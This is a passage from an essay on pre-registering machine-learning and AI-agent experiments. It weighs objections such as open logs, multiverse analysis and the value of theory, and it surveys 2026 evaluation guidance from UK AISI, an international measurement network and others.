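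Others argue that machine learning already has a better safeguard in open code, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducing a result from having reason to believe it. Published code reproduces the version of the experiment that the researcher chose but leaves out those they tried and abandoned, and busy reviewers rarely explore the alternatives themselves.

She is right about code, but she underrates open logs. If the researcher in the bug-finding experiment publishes every run from both arms, any reader can calculate all four metrics and see that only one favors agent B. A complete log may do as much good as a plan against switched metrics, and it works even when nobody registered anything. It doesn't help with runs the researcher left out. Replication on fresh tasks would be better than either. Bell and Kampman (2021) suggest in *Perspectives on Machine Learning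 from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that other teams try to reproduce key findings without the original code, which tests the conclusion instead of the program. But a replication can't undo decisions people made before it appeared, and many small experiments will never get one.

Bell and Kampman also object that any single plan is arbitrary. They describe the possible analyses as a tree that branches at each decision, with a registered plan following only one path. A researcher who registers F1 with a three-line tolerance, for example, does not learn what a one-line tolerance would have given. They propose a multiverse analysis, which reports the results for every reasonable combination of choices. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register the multiverse analysis itself, along with a rule for drawing one conclusion from it.

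A plan could name six versions of F1 and claim an improvement only if agent B leads clearly in all of them. This approach works well for scoring rules because the same runs can be rescored. It works less well for models and prompts, where every extra combination needs new runs. Someone also still has to make an arbitrary choice in advance about which combinations are reasonable.

Pre-registration doesn't forbid unplanned analyses, so the worry that it hinders discovery is partly a misunderstanding. Vaccaro argues that labeling these analyses honestly helps them, because a surprise that later passes a registered test is more convincing than one the researcher pretends to have predicted. The skeptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues objects that if registered work looks more trustworthy and is easier to publish, supervisors will steer students toward safe hypotheses. Exploratory work,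 such as a study of how a language model transfers knowledge between languages, may find patterns that nobody could have listed beforehand. The dialogue's other philosopher replies that such work wouldn't need to be registered, and that a push toward confirmatory research would be welcome.

Labels address the first worry but not the second. In the matched comparison of psychology studies, the pre-registered papers averaged more citations (18.3 against 15.1) and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. Registration may not have caused these differences, but they are consistent with the skeptic's prediction that prestige will attach to it. Conferences could reduce the problem by judging exploratory papers as exploratory work.

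The last objection is that good theory matters more than registration. Bell and Kampman report that some psychologists trace their field's troubles to theories too vague to be wrong, and they see the same weakness in machine learning. A time stamp on "memory helps" doesn't make it a good hypothesis. One can compare the two remedies by asking what share of significant results reflect a real effect. With 80% power, the answers are:

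| Analysis | 10% of tested hypotheses are true | 50% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four independent metrics may count | 32% | 81% |
| One metric, fixed in advance | 64% | 94% |

In this example, better hypotheses help more than registration does, but registration still halves the share of false findings when hypotheses are poor and cuts it by two thirds when they are good. The objection is therefore right to put better hypotheses first, but it would be wrong to imply that researchers have to choose between the two. A precise theory also needs a registered test, like the one Wang, Zhu and colleagues set for the components of ZTE's agent.

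### Guidance in late 2026

ClinicalTrials.gov now holds more than half a million entries, but registering agent experiments is still a proposal. Vaccaro wants conferences to encourage or require it, or at least to ask authors whether they pre-registered and, if not, why. She also wants funders to consider making it a condition of grants.

Official guidance recommends some planning. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from several countries, agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they begin. In July 2026, UK AISI added that evaluators should be clear about which decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. This is close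 to how a good plan would begin, but it doesn't fix a metric or a test, and an evaluator could follow it without leaving a record that outsiders can check.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which software or a language model grades the answers. It is meant mainly for organizations that test other people's models. For more detail it links to NIST's AI 800-2, voluntary guidance that was then an initial public draft. The network plans further advice focusing particularly on agents, whose long and variable runs leave more choices open than a set of questions with fixed answers.

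Researchers are also trying to find out which practices specialists agree on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations more clearly, includes a systematic review of current practice and describes how that review is feeding into a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The study was still under way in June 2026 and had not yet produced an agreed standard.
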